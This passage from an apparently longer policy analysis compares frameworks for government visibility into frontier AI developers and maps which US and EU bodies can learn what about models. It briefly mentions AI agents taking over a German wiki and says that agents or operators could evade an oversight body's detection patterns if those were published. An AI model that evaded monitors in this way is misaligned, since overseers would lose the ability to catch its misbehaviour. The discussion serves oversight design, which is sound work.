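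Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, divide tools. They define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, so their subject is agents already in operation, including those that a company uses only internally. They propose three kinds of measure:

- identifiers, which show that an agent, or a particular agent, took part in an interaction;
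- real-time monitoring, which flags or blocks bad behaviour as it happens;
- activity logs, which record what an agent received and did, for later investigation.

The takeover of the German wiki shows how these measures could work together. With an identifier on each post, volunteers could have seen whose agents had written it, which they usually could not work out for themselves. Real-time monitoring might have stopped the posts, and complete logs would have helped investigators afterwards. All three measures depend on the company that runs the agents. For agents that people run themselves, Chan and colleagues suggest that businesses renting out computing power could watch for very large deployments. They call the three measures complementary, which does not mean they are complete, and none would reveal a model still in training.

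ARI divides the functions of a federal regulator into standards, assurance and transparency. It argues that without standards, companies define safety for themselves; without assurance, the public depends on companies' promises; and without transparency, only the companies can tell whether the standards still fit the most advanced models. These arguments support including each function, but they don't show that the three are enough. ARI's blueprint also includes powers that these three names don't suggest, such as emergency orders that lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. It has no separate forecasting function, though its quarterly filings on research automation would give forecasters better evidence.

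*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) divides the work of a ministry, court or agency that uses AI into six layers: tracking AI capabilities, sorting uses by risk, setting triggers for stricter controls, combining several safeguards, reorganising work around the technology, and reviewing everything on a fixed cycle. Xavier doesn't rely on any single forecast and wants arrangements that would work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Xavier acknowledges that the framework is untested. It also isn't designed to monitor developers, so a tax office could follow all six layers and learn nothing about a company's unreleased models.

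*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from the China-based World Internet Conference, divides the institutions and abilities of whole countries into six dimensions and rates 24 countries on 22 indicators. About two-thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for detecting and monitoring risks, and more than 40% had such arrangements for independent verification. Fewer than 30% had them for sharing risk information and running joint exercises across borders, and only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses.

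The 13 high-income countries were better prepared overall than the eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones, two groups that were roughly level. Three countries are too few to say much about poorer countries in general. The World Internet Conference used public information up to 31 August 2026 and warns against reading the results as a ranking. Its method is probably better at measuring whether institutions exist than how good they are, and it could miss a capable intelligence unit that works in secret.

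| Framework | What it divides | Place of forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | Technical abilities, and the objects they apply to | One problem within monitoring |
| Chan and colleagues, on agents | Tools for observing agents in use | None |
| ARI | Functions of a regulator | None, but filings would help forecasters |
| Xavier | Tasks inside a public body that uses AI | Plans for several futures |
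| World Internet Conference | Institutions and abilities of countries | No indicator of its own |

These frameworks are hard to rank because they serve different purposes. A government could adopt ARI's functions, use agent identifiers as one of its tools and compare its institutions with those of other countries. Forecasting is the weakest part of all five, so a government that designed its offices around any one of them would probably get too little warning about models that do not exist yet.

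### Three meanings of "complete"

A division of work is complete, in one sense, if officials have the information they need for every decision. They can test this by listing the facts a decision depends on and checking that some office supplies each one. In the earlier hospital example, the health secretary needed to know how many hospitals ran the vulnerable software, and information about AI developers would not have answered that. Monitoring, forecasting and oversight of developers therefore cannot supply all the information officials need, and other parts of government have to supply the rest.

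A framework can also be complete in the sense that no necessary function is missing. The test is to look for a question about a developer that none of the functions would cover. Monitoring covers the present and forecasting covers the future, but neither obviously covers the past, such as the irregular activity that OpenAI detected two months before the Hugging Face attack. Oversight fills that gap if it includes investigating past conduct, as it does for Taylor and colleagues. If a government defined oversight only as checking current reports, nobody would be responsible for finding out what went wrong.

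The third sense is that somebody actually performs each function. A law or an organisation chart is poor evidence of this. For example, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from developers in 2024 but never finished the rule. A better test is to ask which office last did the job, when, and what it produced.

The forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* shows how far policies can fall short even on paper. It scores 21 policy instruments against 29 types of risk, from 0 for silence to 3 for real provisions with enforcement, and the average score is 0.64. It also groups the risks into eight areas, which gives 168 combinations of instrument and risk area. The instruments don't address the risks in 58% of these combinations and only mention them in another 30%. About 2%, or three or four combinations, have provisions with enforcement.

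A low average score does not mean that each law is bad, because a law written to deal with one risk will naturally leave out most of the others. The scores also cover only the text of the laws, and an agency may never use the enforcement powers that a law gives it. The share of functions that somebody performs could therefore be lower than the scores, or higher where officials and companies cooperate without a law.

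A government can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose it sets up a forecasting office that publishes a careful report every year, so the function exists and somebody performs it. But if the office never estimates when criminals will be able to download a model that can attack hospitals, the health ministry still lacks the forecast it needs for its budget.

### When two offices do the same job

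A gap is a question that no office answers, and an overlap is one that two offices both answer. Overlap wastes money, and it can create a gap if each office assumes the other is doing the checking. Suppose a company runs 100 internal AI systems and two auditors can each examine 60. If both choose the same 60, nobody examines the other 40. If they coordinate, they can cover all 100 and both examine 20 of them.

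Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes combined assurance, in which a company's internal and external auditors coordinate their work. He also warns that senior managers can capture an internal audit team, which is a good reason to let an outsider repeat some of its checks.

The 20 shared systems can also show how much both auditors are missing. Suppose the first auditor finds 12 faults in them, the second finds 10, and five of the faults are the same. Biologists use a simple formula to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping, and it works here too:

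estimated total = (12 × 10) / 5 = 24

The auditors have found 17 different faults between them, so they have probably missed about seven. The formula assumes that each auditor's chance of finding a fault does not depend on whether the other found it. If both notice mainly the easy faults, the number missed is higher.

Monitoring and forecasting overlap because forecasters need measurements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends monitoring concrete indicators, such as performance on real tasks and the rate of new algorithms, to reduce uncertainty about future progress. Sarma and colleagues connect indicators to disputes among forecasters. For example, the share of research that AI performs is evidence on whether progress will speed up, and the results of increasingly expensive training runs are evidence on whether extra computing power still brings gains. It still makes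 sense to keep monitoring and forecasting somewhat separate, because people who have published a forecast may be tempted to choose measurements that support it.

### A test grid for the United States

The grid below, which is not taken from any published framework, has a row for each of the five kinds of fact that a developer can keep to itself. Its columns are the questions that monitoring, forecasting and oversight are meant to answer: what is happening now, what will happen next, and whether the developer's claims are true. Each cell gives the main recipient of the answer and any legal power the recipient has to obtain it, as of December 2026. "Voluntary" means that the developer chooses to cooperate, and "no power" means that the recipient relies on public evidence.

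| Hidden fact | Now | Next | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model exists | CAISI and the NSA, for models that developers share; voluntary | Outside forecasters, from chips and data centres; no power | Nobody regularly |
| What it can do | CAISI and the NSA, from tests; voluntary | Outside forecasters, from released models; no power | CAISI, by running its own tests; voluntary |
| How the company uses it | California's emergency office, from summaries of risk; state law | Outside forecasters, from surveys and published figures; no power | Invited reviewers such as METR; voluntary |
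| How the company safeguards it | The public, from safety frameworks; state law | The public, from promises in those frameworks; state law | Independent auditors; Illinois law |
| What the company plans | Reviewing agencies, for planned releases; voluntary | Outside forecasters, from hiring and spending; no power | Nobody regularly |

Thirteen of the 15 cells have some kind of answer for the United States, but only four are backed by law. All four rely on state laws, and three concern safeguards. Federal officials depend on cooperation or public evidence for everything else. The export-control order of June 2026 showed that they can stop access to a model, but it did not create a regular duty to inform them about models.

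The top row is the most serious weakness because the other rows depend on it. A regulator that doesn't know a model exists cannot ask how a company uses it.

President Biden's 2023 order put a legal duty behind four more cells: which models exist now, which will exist next, what current models can do, and what companies plan. If it were still in force alongside the state laws, eight cells would have legal support instead of four. New York's law will add another recipient when it takes effect in January but will not fill either of the empty cells.

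The "next" column is also weak, because its only legal support comes from safety frameworks, in which companies promise what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. In many frameworks, the company promises only to consider a pause, which is a poor basis for predicting whether it would pause. No American law gives forecasters regular data from inside developers.

Officials can use the grid to check the three decisions discussed earlier. To decide whether to delay a release, they need to know what the model can do and whether the test results are true, and they depend on the developer's cooperation for both. To decide when to fund defences, they need early notice that a model exists and a forecast of when its abilities will spread. They have no right to that notice, and the forecasters can't see internal models. For talks with another state, they need everything in the grid for each country's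 developers.

In an American grid for Chinese developers, CAISI can test the models they release, but intelligence agencies would be the main recipients of almost everything else, and they have no legal power to make these companies answer. Barnett wants governments to track progress abroad as well as at home, partly to judge the overall level of risk. A country that filled every cell for its own companies would still lack information about progress abroad.

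Some of the filled cells may also represent work that nobody is doing. In August it was still unclear whether any company was complying with California's law, and Illinois passed its audit requirement only in 2026. The evidence of work is best for current capabilities, where CAISI has completed dozens of evaluations, but CAISI's budget is too small to cover every important model at every developer.

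### The same grid for the European Union

The main recipient in the EU is the European Commission's AI Office, and the law supports much more of the grid.

| Hidden fact | What the Commission can obtain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model exists | Notice within two weeks when a model passes the computing threshold, or when the developer learns that it will | Purely internal models may fall outside the law |
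| What it can do | A detailed report when the model goes on the market; the Commission's own tests | Much less information before then |
| How the company uses it | Documents and information on request | No regular report on internal use |
| How the company safeguards it | The company's safety framework; documents on request | The company writes the framework |
| What the company plans | Notice of training that will pass the threshold | Little about other plans |

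On paper, EU law supports about ten of the 15 cells. In the first four rows, it covers the present and the truth of reports. It also covers notice of coming models and the promises in safety frameworks. It is weakest on forecasts of capabilities and use, and on most of the row on plans.

That total holds only if the AI Act covers the model, which is uncertain for models used only by their developer. The Commission's enforcement powers are also new, so there is little evidence yet of how well the Commission will perform these functions.

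### What the three questions leave out

The grid has no columns for the power to collect information, the protection of sources, verification between states, interpretation or delivery. A supporter of the division into monitoring, forecasting and oversight can reply that these five support the three functions and are not additional ones. One way to test that reply is to ask, for each of the five, whether a decision maker would learn anything new about a developer from it alone.

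Legal power is better recorded in each cell of the grid than treated as a separate category, because a government may have it for one kind of fact and lack it for another. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience argues that a government must first know where and how frontier development is happening, and be able to ask questions about it. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* goes further and favours supervisors who follow companies continuously and can use their own judgement to give advice, demand changes or delay a product. Such supervisors would learn more than occasional auditors. But a power to ask questions produces information only when somebody uses it to ask what is happening, what will happen or whether a claim is true.

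Protecting sources is also a supporting job. It doesn't produce evidence, but neglecting it can ruin the other work. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an international body to monitor highly capable AI agents and warns that both people and AI systems would have reasons to attack it. If the body published the exact patterns it used to detect misbehaviour, an agent or its operator could avoid them. The paper therefore recommends that the body share those patterns with only a few people and match the AI companies' security.

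Verification between states looks more like a separate function. When the United States and China check each other's promises, neither has legal power over the other, and each needs evidence it can accept without trusting the other. Reuel and colleagues list the tools for this as open problems, including ways to verify where chips are and what they are doing. Still, the purpose is the same as in domestic oversight, which is to establish whether a claim is true. The findings go to two governments instead of a regulator, and the power to check comes from a treaty instead of a statute. The reply holds here, provided that nobody assumes a domestic auditor could do the job.

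Setting standards is another candidate, since ARI makes it one of its three functions. An auditor needs some standard to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. But choosing that standard means deciding how much risk the public should bear, which is the decision maker's job, although visibility can inform the choice.

Interpretation is the hardest case for the reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a score of 90% on a programming test does not show that a model can build working software, and Barnett notes how hard it is to turn benchmark results into a level of risk. An expert who explains what a score means for hospitals tells a minister something new. The reply works only if interpretation is part of each function, so that an office that collects scores it cannot understand is not really monitoring. That definition is fair, but it could hide a weakness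 that all three functions share.

More disclosure may not fix this weakness. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares six existing arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing tools in American courts to AI companies' voluntary commitments. It argues that disclosure restores oversight when the obstacle is a trade secret, but not when AI systems are far more capable than the people overseeing them. The evidence is limited because the same author devised and applied the framework, and six cases cannot separate the effect of capable AI from that of new institutions. Manheim and Homewood make a related point about ordinary reviews, where a second reviewer can catch a colleague's slip, but more reviewers won't help if none understands the system well enough to recognise the fault.

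Delivery adds no new fact about a developer, so under the test it counts as a supporting job. But visibility means that a decision maker can learn something in time, and all three functions can succeed while the decision maker learns it too late. In the hospital example, the testers did their work well, but the health secretary read the result two days after the release. Monitoring, forecasting and oversight therefore cover the questions to ask about developers reasonably completely, but an organisation planned around them alone would be missing a role. A government that hired only monitors, forecasters and auditors would have nobody whose main job was to get their findings to a minister.
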